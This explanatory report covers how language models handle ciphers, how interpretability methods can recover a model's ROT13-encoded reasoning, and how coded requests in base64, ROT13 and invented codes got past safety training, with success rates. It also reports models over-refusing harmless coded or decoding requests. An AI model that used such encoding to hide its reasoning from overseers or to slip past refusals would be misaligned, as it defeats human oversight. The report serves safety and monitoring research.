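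All three of those ciphers appear in textbooks, however, so a model can recognise them and apply what it knows. The invented ciphers are a better test of learning. Claude averaged 77% on ROT13, Atbash and Polybius but 34% on the three invented ciphers, and o1 averaged 73% and 31%. The invented ones may simply be harder. Still, Claude scored 58% on ParityShift with only three examples, far more than it could have got by recognising a familiar cipher. o1's 50% on DualAvgCode is less impressive, since OpenAI had published a similar puzzle and its solution.

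A model can work out the rule and still score low, because the texts average 134 characters and one wrong character counts as a failure. A model that gets each character right 99.5% of the time would produce only about half of the texts without an error. Such errors probably explain part of the Vigenère results. Comparing a plain text with its enciphered version letter by letter gives the shift at each position, which soon reveals the keyword. Applying the keyword to a new text means keeping one's place in it for over a hundred characters, and no model managed this more than 7% of the time.

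These models date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, so their scores are useful for comparing performance across ciphers but badly out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

### Rare programming languages, with and without tools

Programming languages are a useful comparison because some are as rare as an obscure cipher and a computer can check the model's answers. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can solve 80 short programming problems in five languages designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, and Unlambda programs are built from a few basic functions.

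The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting) and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sharma and Chopra note that leading systems score 85% to 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard coding tests. Their own comparison is more informative because it uses the same 80 problems in every language. The top models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the rare languages. Every prompt included the language's documentation, and adding three solved programs raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

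GPT-5.4's errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it mostly wrote valid programs, but they often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of its attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran. Sharma and Chopra say the benchmark is hard partly because the languages are scarce in training data, but more because their syntax is awkward by design. This makes the effects of rarity and difficulty hard to separate, and the scores don't follow scarcity closely. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has over 20 times as many projects on GitHub.

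Results a few months later were very different. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. This time each model worked as an agent that could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. The table compares the two models tested in both studies. For the earlier study, it uses the best of the five prompting methods.

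| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck program and then tested the output, so GPT-5.4's success did not come from fluency in Brainfuck. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In Python the model can name each memory cell and reuse working pieces of code, whereas in raw Brainfuck it has to keep track of all this itself.

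When Sharma and colleagues banned generators and made the agents write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 dropped from solving 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's score was still 36%, well above the 6.2% from prompting alone, so being able to test and revise helped a lot. Most of the remaining improvement came from moving the work into a language the model knew well.

Weaker models gained little from written advice based on Opus's method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both unaided and with the advice, but 64 with a small library of working Python helper code. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. GPT-4o had similar trouble with shift ciphers, where it could write out a correct substitution table and then fail to apply it.

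The six agents' average scores across the four languages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, a common test that uses real Python projects, their scores were within seven points of each other. A model's score on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle an unfamiliar format.

An agent with Python can decode nearly any published encoding in a line or two of code, however rare the encoding is. A model writing a chain of thought can't run a program in the middle of a sentence, so results without tools better indicate what it could do there. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, and the best current models may well do better both with and without tools.

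### Breaking a code without the key

Two reports from August and September 2026 describe models deciphering historical messages that human codebreakers had failed to solve. In both cases the model found the key in a book.

The blog post *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes a message that German operators sent on 27 November 1918. The message uses the ADFGVX cipher, which has two stages. The first stage replaces each letter or digit with a pair of letters that mark its row and column in a six-by-six grid, using only A, D, F, G, V and X. In the second stage, the sender writes these letters in rows under a keyword and copies them out column by column, taking the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters. This separates the two halves of each pair, so counting common letters no longer reveals much.

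Astra used the keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, German for a movement of troops. It has 19 letters and the message has 170, so there are eight full rows and a last row of 18. Eighteen columns therefore hold nine letters each and the last, under G, holds eight. T comes 16th in alphabetical order and the first R comes 13th, which is enough to find the first pair:

```
T: 15 columns come before it, 14 × 9 + 8 = 134 letters, so it starts at letter 135, an A
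R: 12 columns come before it, 11 × 9 + 8 = 107 letters, so it starts at letter 108, a V
Row A, column V of the grid holds E, the first letter of "EIN"
```

The rest reads as German with a few errors. It reports that an English cruiser had arrived at Sevastopol, on a date ending in 4, and that an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th. Astra then checked the log of HMS Canterbury, which shows the ship reaching Sevastopol on 24 November and an Allied squadron arriving two days later. The solution is almost certainly right, because a wrong key would not produce 85 characters of nearly correct German that also match the log.

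The keyword appears in a book on German military ciphers by J. Rives Childs, which lists it as in use from 9 December 1918, twelve days after this message. Astra suggested that this is why earlier solvers had missed it. Codebreakers had already read hundreds of messages from the same traffic, but prinz knew of no earlier solution to this one. Solving it meant trying a known key outside its recorded dates, recognising damaged German and confirming the result from an independent source, which is much easier than recovering an unknown key from 170 letters alone.

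The other case concerns Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist whose *Logopandecteision* of 1653 contains a puzzle known as the Cyphral Distich, made up of two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Fable proposed a solution after 44 minutes. The book also contains 32 numbered petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations. Fable took the first number in a line as a word position in the first petition, the second number as a word position in the second petition, and so on, and wrote down the first letter of each word. This produces two rhyming lines, "O God uphold King Charls the Second and" and "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

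If the counts are exact, chance can't explain this. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so about 2^64 of the 26^64 (about 2^301) possible 64-letter strings are plausible English. A wrong rule would therefore produce readable English about once in 2^237 attempts. A solver who can miscount by a few words in either direction has far more freedom to find readable text.

Not everyone accepts the solution. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, took it as correct and attributed it to models being good at searching and testing. In the comments on his post, one reader linked to a refutation. Another quoted a Wikipedia passage, unsourced at the time, according to which someone had inspected the 1653 original in the British Library and found that the cipher doesn't come after the 32nd petition. The same reader noted that Jaff's account seems to rely on an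 1834 edition. The cipher's position matters for how Fable found the clue, since Jaff says that the numbers come straight after the petitions, but it doesn't affect which letters the rule gives. The solution would fail if the words in the original text don't yield those letters, and a count of 64 words can show whether they do.

A longer puzzle by Urquhart, with 285 numbers, offers some support. Fable applied nearly the same rule to it, using pages of *The Jewel*, another of Urquhart's books, in place of petitions. This gave a rhyming royalist prayer, apart from nine letters that make no sense. By Fable's own count, 231 of the 275 readable positions match exactly, and the other 44 are one to three words off. Those 44 are weak evidence because allowing near misses makes it easier to find a word that fits. The exact matches are much stronger evidence, particularly because nearly all of them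 fall on the first word on the page that starts with the required letter. A person making the puzzle by hand would naturally choose words this way, whereas a false solution would not be expected to show this pattern.

Neither case gives a success rate. Jaff had spent months asking other models to crack an important cipher, with no verified result. Fable looked through several puzzles before settling on this one, and Jaff steered it away from the hardest, such as the unsolved last part of Kryptos, a coded sculpture at CIA headquarters.

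## What happens inside a model that reads or writes coded text?

A model that writes in code seems to work out what to say in much the same internal form it uses for plain English, and to convert it into code only in its last layers. Researchers have used this to recover a model's ROT13 reasoning from its internal activity without using the cipher. But they had taught the model ROT13 by lightly training it on translations of its own English reasoning, which may be why its internal activity still contained English. No published work seems to have tested the same method on a code that a model developed by itself.

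### Early signs: features for base64

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, the units that compute some of the numbers, and Anthropic found one that responded to base64. But most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

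Bricken and colleagues therefore split the activations into "features", each of which is a direction that can involve many neurons:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the vector of activations for one token, b is a constant offset, each d is the fixed direction for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on this token. A second, smaller network learned the directions from 8 billion samples. Training penalised the use of many features at once, so the network learned to represent each token with a few features from a long list.

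The language model had only one layer, with 512 neurons. When the researchers allowed 512 features, one responded to base64. When they allowed 4,096, that feature split into three. One responded mostly to letters in base64 and another mostly to digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings it responded to, which contained ordinary text. For example, it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 for six spaces. The strings that most strongly activated the other two did not contain ordinary text. A separate feature responded to hexadecimal.

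The digit feature exists because the tokenizer would merge two neighbouring digits into one token. The token after a single-digit token therefore can't start with a digit, and the feature makes digits less likely there. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar base64 feature, so it probably wasn't an accident of one training run.

These features show that even a tiny model learns to recognise base64 and predict more of it, but not that it can decode any. The feature for base64 that encodes text could work by recognising a few common strings, and nothing suggests that the model represented the text's meaning.

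### How the logit lens works

To find out what a larger model has in mind partway through its layers, researchers often use the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. A transformer normally converts a vector into a prediction only after the last layer. It compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score (a logit), and then turns the scores into probabilities. The stored vectors together form the unembedding matrix. Vectors have the same length in every layer, so one can apply this last step early:

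1. Run the model on a text and save the vector h for one token after some middle layer.
2. Multiply h by the unembedding matrix U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities, in proportion to e raised to each score.
4. Repeat for the other layers and see how the most likely token changes.

Suppose a model is about to write "bridge" in ROT13, starting with the token "oe". In this made-up case, vectors have two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The stored vectors are (2, 0) for "bridge", (1, 0) for "river" and (0, 2) for "oe".

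| Layer | h | Score for "bridge" | Score for "river" | Score for "oe" | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | "bridge", 79% |
| Last | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | "oe", 99.5% |

The later layers add (−2, 2), which replaces the English word with the start of its coded form. Someone reading only the output would see "oe", while the logit lens would show "bridge".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this method. The method assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last layer, which is often false for early layers. It is also correlational. If "bridge" appears in the lens, the vector resembles the one for "bridge", but later layers might not use that information.

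### The shared-meaning hypothesis

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 during short translation tasks, such as turning the French "fleur" into Chinese. The lens showed nothing useful in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. English was neither the input nor the output language, but it made up about 90% of the training data.

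Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that Llama's middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Another possible explanation is that Llama translates everything into English and then works from the translation.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended this idea to ordinary text, arithmetic and program code. They propose that the early layers convert any kind of input into a shared form, the middle layers work on it, and the last layers convert the result into whatever the output requires. For 1,000 passages of Chinese text, Llama 3's vectors from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. Similarly, when the input was a sum written in digits, the English word for the missing number was about as likely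 as the digit until around layer 25. Wu and colleagues also used English words to change the vectors in the middle layers while the model was processing another kind of input, and the output changed in the expected way. This is better evidence than the lens alone, because it shows that the later layers use the information in those vectors.

A model that represents different languages in a shared form doesn't have to learn each fact separately in each language. If it has read in English that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, it can use that fact to answer a question in Chinese. Similarly, a model that can connect ROT13 to the form it uses for English can apply what it knows to the coded text.

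In this account, the middle language need not be English. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained mostly on Chinese passed through Chinese when it read English, and that BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear middle language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that the leading words in an audio model's middle layers were 52.6% English and 38.5% Chinese, although the recordings and prompts were all in English.

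The logit lens may also exaggerate how much English a model uses internally. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. The other two methods favoured the languages of the task. One was a "tuned lens", which learns to translate each layer into the format of the last one, and the other compares a vector with typical vectors for each language. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it may hide English that the model really does use in its intermediate layers. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of what the model does.

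This dispute matters less for an overseer who wants to read coded reasoning, because a method biased towards English is convenient for them as long as it produces the right English words.

### Ciphers in models without special training

In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in codes. They asked three models with eight or nine billion parameters to encode common words in ten codes without writing out their reasoning, and applied the logit lens to the prompts the models answered correctly.

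When Llama 3.1 changed "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. From layer 28 the model began to break it into pieces ("wat", then "wa", then "w"), and the coded characters appeared only in the last two layers. Qwen 3 went through the same stages slightly later. The English word appeared at layer 32 of 36 and the coded letters in the last two. In translation from code to English, the lens showed whole English words and no letter-by-letter decoding.

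Google's Gemma 2 was an exception when it wrote base64. The lens showed the first two coded characters but never the English word. Base64 has no fixed match between letters and characters, so Gemma may have memorised the coded forms of common words. Using the lens to look for English can therefore miss some codes even when the model uses them correctly.

The results come from single words and mostly from easy codes. Llama got 12 of 30 prompts right in leetspeak, which leaves most letters unchanged, but none in ROT13. Qwen got five right in ROT13.

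Gross and colleagues also tried to make models write in cipher by changing their activations. They subtracted a model's activations on plain text from its activations on the same text in ROT13. The difference is a direction that should represent "write in ROT13", and they added it while the model answered questions. Llama 3.1 sometimes answered in Swahili, Welsh or Somali. In a smaller Llama, directions for shifts of 7 and 21 mostly produced ROT13 when the model had to encode a word or find the word that matched a definition, which fits the evidence that models know ROT13 far better than rare shifts. The activations for ciphers were also close to those for rarely written languages. The models may be treating ciphers as obscure languages, or the direction may just represent "unusual text". GPT-4o identified the languages, and some of the output, particularly from the smaller model, was not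 really in the language it appeared to be in.

### Recovering a whole chain of thought from ROT13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) asked whether someone could rebuild a model's fully encoded reasoning from its activations without knowing the code.

Recording the activations of a model that reasons in code requires a model whose weights are public. Prompting did not produce one. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models failed to write legible ROT13 reasoning even when asked for the capital of Hawaii, and even with the letter table in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

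So Fang and Marks trained a model to reason in ROT13. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. They collected its responses to 100,000 questions that real users had asked chatbots, then used a program to convert the reasoning into ROT13, leaving the final answers in English. They removed responses whose reasoning had no Latin letters to convert and trained the model on the remaining 85,500 for two passes, which took about 25 hours on five GPUs.

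The training adjusted relatively few numbers. It used a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. A typical matrix in this model is 8,192 by 8,192, so it has about 67 million entries. At the setting Fang and Marks used, the correction to a matrix of that size is the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, or about 0.2% as many. They did not change the unembedding matrix, so the logit lens compared activations with the same token vectors as before.

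The test had 50 questions with two hidden steps. One question asked for the capital of the state in which the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, and then answer Sacramento. Counting close misspellings as correct, the model named the right person in its coded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, and 72% of its final answers were right. Getting the state right mattered more for the answer than getting the person right, as expected, since the capital depends only on the state. These results don't show whether the model needed the coded text to find the answer.

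Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens at every word of the coded reasoning and measured the probability it gave to the English translation of the word the model was writing. This probability was low in the early layers and highest around layer 58 of 80. A possible explanation, based on the shared-meaning hypothesis, is that the original model already computed the next English word in its middle layers. The model was then trained to write the same reasoning in a different spelling, and the simplest way to do that is to keep the existing computation and change the spelling in the layers after it.

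The table shows what the lens produced for part of one reasoning text, about the birthplace of the US president in 1905.

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's ROT13, decoded | I need to find out where Theodore Roosevelt was born |
| Logit lens, layer 40 | need needs information know Ang pire Fountain ese birth where |
| Logit lens, layer 60 | need q find q out where TR Theodore ed ore Roosevelt |
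| Logit lens, layer 58, confident tokens only | next need find out where Roosevelt was born |

At layer 40 the text is mostly unreadable, but some of the meaning is still recognizable. At layer 60 the lens shows "TR", Roosevelt's initials, just before his name, so it sometimes captures the idea of the person as well as the next word. A few Chinese words also appear, such as the one for "should" next to the English "should".

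### Rebuilding and grading the text

To turn this output into sentences, Fang and Marks built a pipeline that never uses the ROT13 table:

1. The model answers a question, and a program records its activations.
2. The logit lens gives the most likely token at each position in the reasoning, and the program drops repeated words.
3. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters receives the list of words as a "corrupted" transcript and rewrites it as a readable paragraph.
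4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama compares the paragraph with the true reasoning and scores the similarity from 0 to 10.

A score of 0 means that every sentence is about something different, and 10 means that every sentence has the same meaning. The researchers know the cipher, so they can decode the true reasoning and use it for grading.

They compared the scores with two baselines. The first was the score for reasoning texts from two randomly chosen questions. This matters because all 50 questions ask for a state capital, so even unrelated texts share many phrases. The second was the score when the grader received the raw ROT13, which shows how much credit a text could earn without the pipeline.

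Text rebuilt from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40. Averaging the lens over nine neighbouring layers barely helped. The largest further gain came from keeping a token from layer 58 only if its score passed a confidence threshold. This removed most of the stray fragments, as the last row of the table shows, so the small Llama had fewer misleading words to explain.

The rebuilt texts are good enough to show an overseer what the model was working on, but they contain errors that would matter in an investigation. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly named Hillary Clinton as the secretary of state in 2009. The lens also produced the fragment "Cond" several times, and the small Llama expanded it into Condoleezza Rice, serving under George W. Bush. The rebuilt text therefore names Rice in its first half and Clinton in its second. Rice held the office until January 2009,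 so the fragment may reflect an alternative that the model represented but never wrote down. If so, the lens revealed something that decoding the ROT13 would have missed, and the rewriting step then turned it into a false statement. In the Sally Ride case, the rebuilt text gives her birthplace as Sacramento, while the reasoning gave only California.

Two features of the test probably make the method look better than it would be in practice. The small Llama can fill gaps in a story about Sally Ride from general knowledge, but it could not do this for a plan or a private fact that was not in its training data. Fang and Marks also identified layer 58 as the best layer by checking the lens against the true translations. An overseer facing an unknown code would have to choose a layer some other way, perhaps by looking for the most readable output. This seems feasible, but the experiment did not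 test it.

They also tried activation probes, which detect a specific idea. To make a probe for Sally Ride, they recorded the model's activations on her name in plain English and subtracted its activations on random words. They then compared the result with the activations in the coded reasoning. The two were most similar where the coded text mentioned her, and the probes worked best around layer 20. So the model represents a coded name much as it represents the plain one, long before the logit lens can read it. Unlike the logit lens, however, a probe can only detect an idea that someone has thought to look for.

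### Would this work on a code that a model developed itself?

ROT13 is close to the easiest case, since it maps to English letter for letter, and the training examples were translations of the model's own English reasoning. Fang and Marks acknowledge that this may have led the model to keep its English representations. A code that developed during reinforcement learning would have no English original to translate. The reward would depend on the answer, and the model could change both what its middle layers do and how it spells the result.

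The size of this risk depends on how much later training changes the model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning in current models is probably too weak to overcome the habit of readable writing learned in pretraining, but warns that far more of it could make reasoning less readable. The same argument plausibly applies to the middle layers, which pretraining also shaped.

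Some evidence suggests that training can move the middle layers away from English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first word of the reasoning in CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese. Japanese tokens were already likely in the early layers, so this model does not seem to form its reasoning in English and translate it at the end. The result shows that models don't always have to go through English, though Japanese is still a language that people can read. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that activations for common languages resemble those for English more closely than activations for rare languages do. If models treat ciphers like rare languages, as Gross and colleagues suggest, reasoning in an unfamiliar code might be less tied to English than reasoning in a familiar one such as ROT13.

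Other work is more encouraging about reading hidden reasoning, though it does not involve ciphers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) had DeepSeek V3 write ten dots before answering questions that require adding two remembered numbers. The dots carry no decodable message, but the logit lens found the first number in the activations over the early dots, the second number later, and then the sum. When the model answered wrongly, the activations usually contained both numbers but not the sum. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied models that pass vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. Comparing these vectors with the vocabulary often revealed the expected steps, more often when the answer was right. Apparently a model can keep its intermediate results close to ordinary words even when it doesn't have to write them down.

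The steps in these tasks are short, and single tokens, such as numbers, can name them. A private language could be harder to read with the logit lens. Fang and Marks mention a report that GPT-5 used the word "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason. If such a word had a private meaning, the lens might show a plain equivalent in the middle layers, or just "marinade" again. The lens could show an idea that has no word in the vocabulary only as a group of related words.

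The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), removes some of these limits. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations affects what the model writes now or later, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The average gives a matrix J that converts a vector h from that layer into the format of the last layer, so the lens applies the unembedding matrix to Jh instead of h. This makes some earlier layers readable, which would be useful here because the probes found meaning near layer 20 that the ordinary lens could not show. The first third of the layers still gives mostly noise, and the method is limited to ideas that fit in one token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens useful but limited and recommends it for generating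 hypotheses about odd behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in sentences rather than single tokens. They train one copy of a model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and they reward descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can express ideas that have no single word, but they can also invent details, much as the small Llama did with Condoleezza Rice. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true when it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

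Readings of a private code would also be hard to check. Fang and Marks could score their pipeline because anyone can decode ROT13, but a private code has no known decoding to compare against. Researchers would have to test a reading by changing the model's activations. If the lens shows "California" during coded reasoning about Sally Ride, they could replace that part of the activations with the equivalent for "Ohio" and see whether the answer changes from Sacramento to Columbus. The Jacobian lens allows such swaps. A change to Columbus would be good evidence that the model was using the state the lens showed, even if nobody could decode the text.

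## Why have coded requests got past safety training?

Coded requests have got past safety training because models learned the codes from text across the web, while the training that taught them to refuse probably consisted almost entirely of requests in ordinary language. In one 2023 test, GPT-4 refused nearly every harmful request in plain English but answered about a third of the same requests in base64. Common codes have since become much less effective, though unfamiliar ones worked better. A model's own refusals are now only one of several defences.

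### Mismatched generalization

A jailbreak presents a request in a way that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where a model can handle inputs that its safety training did not cover.

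Wei and colleagues' main example is base64. Pretraining includes a lot of base64, so a large model learns to read it and then tends to follow instructions written in it. Safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, which they think probably contains no requests as unnatural as base64 strings. A dangerous word in base64 looks nothing like the English word, so a model that has partly learned to refuse based on how dangerous requests usually look, rather than what they mean, might not refuse.

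The previous section described evidence that models represent coded and plain text similarly in their middle layers, which suggests that refusals should carry over to coded requests to some extent. They did, but only partly. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, sent the requests to three models from spring 2023, and labelled the replies by hand. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and leaves out replies that were off topic or showed that the model hadn't understood.

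| Model and code | Refused | Answered | Unclear or not understood | Answered, as a share of requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain English | 94% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-4, leetspeak | 84% | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-4, base64 | 66% | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 22% | 16% | 62% | 42% |
| Claude v1.3, base64 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 40% |
| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 6% | 3% | 91% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, base64 | 6% | 3% | 91% | 33% |

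It helps to split the risk into two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(model understands) × P(model does not refuse, given that it understands)

Pretraining raises the first factor and safety training lowers the second. GPT-3.5 looks far safer than GPT-4 in base64 because it understood only three of the 32 requests, of which it answered one. Among requests that a model understood, the share it answered was similar for all three models in base64 and ROT13, and far above GPT-4's 3% in plain English. Two of these shares, both 33%, are based on only three requests each, so this is only suggestive. The share for leetspeak, which leaves most letters unchanged, was much closer to the plain English result, as one would expect if safety training also works on inputs that resemble its examples.

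In the base64 rows, both the request and the reply had to be in base64. Encoding only one of them was less effective. GPT-4 answered 9% of the time when only the request was in base64 and 6% when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues conclude that what a model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse. A reply that begins in readable English may give the model a better chance to recognise what it is about to say. Base64 was also more effective when combined with other techniques, and one combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude.

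The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their safety training data. But a failure to understand the requests doesn't explain the harmful answers, since the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if it was on topic.

### Why GPT-4 did worse than its predecessor

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, held conversations in code with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 199 requests from each of 11 areas of harm, in English and Chinese, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was unsafe. With the most effective English encoding, 72.1% of GPT-4's replies and 23.7% of GPT-3.5's were unsafe on average. In Chinese the figures were 45.2% and 17.4%.

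Much of this difference seems to come from how well each model understood the codes. Human readers judged a sample of 50 replies per code. In a Caesar cipher, they found 94% of GPT-4's replies natural and relevant, and none of GPT-3.5's. In the best English encoding, 48% of GPT-3.5's replies and all of GPT-4's were relevant. For requests about crime in that encoding, 37.2% of all GPT-3.5's replies and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. If only relevant replies can be unsafe, roughly three quarters of GPT-3.5's relevant replies were unsafe, slightly more than GPT-4's share. GPT-4 was more dangerous because it could give relevant replies to more requests, and it doesn't seem to have been any more willing to answer harmful ones.

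The study probably overstates how much the codes contributed. The researchers surrounded each request with instructions and examples of unsafe replies. With similar instructions and examples but no cipher, 70.9% of GPT-4's English replies about crime were unsafe, about as many as with the most effective encoding. The unsafe examples alone raised the rate to only 1%. The instructions and examples together therefore explain many of the unsafe replies, and the results don't show how much the code added.

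Yuan and colleagues also found that ciphers missing from pretraining data did not work at the time, because the models couldn't follow them. This limited the problem to codes that developers could list and train against.

### Common codes became less effective

By 2024 that limit had weakened. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 50 harmful requests, using both common codes and codes that were rare on the web or invented by the researchers. They added a sentence to each request to encourage the model to answer. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, labelled unsafe.

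| Model | Plain English, with the nudge | Base64: decoded correctly | Base64: unsafe replies | Most effective unfamiliar code: unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 78% | 44% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0% | 16% | 88% |

GPT-4o could decode every base64 request but gave an unsafe reply to only one in ten. Handa and colleagues think that developers had added common codes to their safety training. This is plausible, since adding them is the simplest remedy for mismatched generalization, short of removing the codes from pretraining data. But the training didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar codes, where the rate of unsafe replies was four times as high. When the researchers layered one code on top of another, GPT-4o still decoded 92% of the requests in the most effective combination, and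 78% of its replies were unsafe. In the version of the work presented at NeurIPS 2025, layering raised the rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 60% to 72%.

The results for the two Llama models are weaker evidence about codes, because these models often answered the same requests when they were written in plain English. For the smaller Llama, base64 reduced the rate from 66% to 16%, presumably because the model couldn't read the requests. The judge may also have made mistakes. It labelled 28% of the larger Llama's replies to ROT13 requests unsafe, although that model hadn't correctly decoded any of them. Handa and colleagues suggest that models can act on a request they have only partly decoded, which may explain some of these cases.

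Newer results on open models also show limited effects from common codes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested 150 harmful requests in base64 on two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. About a fifth of the replies scored above a low threshold for harm. After the researchers removed selected weights from the models (pruning), this fell to 2% and 3%. The study has no ROT13 results because none of its open models could decode ROT13.

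Safety training on coded requests can hinder legitimate users. Handa and colleagues rewrote their requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming words, for instance by asking how to neutralise a poison. In the worst case, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly treated 16% of the coded versions as unsafe. A content moderator, for example, may also need to decode a harmful message without wanting help to act on it. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models only to decode text written in four simple codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions.

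Refusals explain only part of this drop. With a Caesar cipher, exact decoding fell from 99% to 64%, and average similarity to the correct text fell almost as much, as happens when a model gives no decoding at all. With Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, exact decoding fell from 90% to 58%, but the output was still 92% similar to the correct text, so many of those failures must have been small errors. GPT-4o's exact decoding fell much less across the four codes, from 48% to 42%, so a developer can apparently choose how cautious to be.

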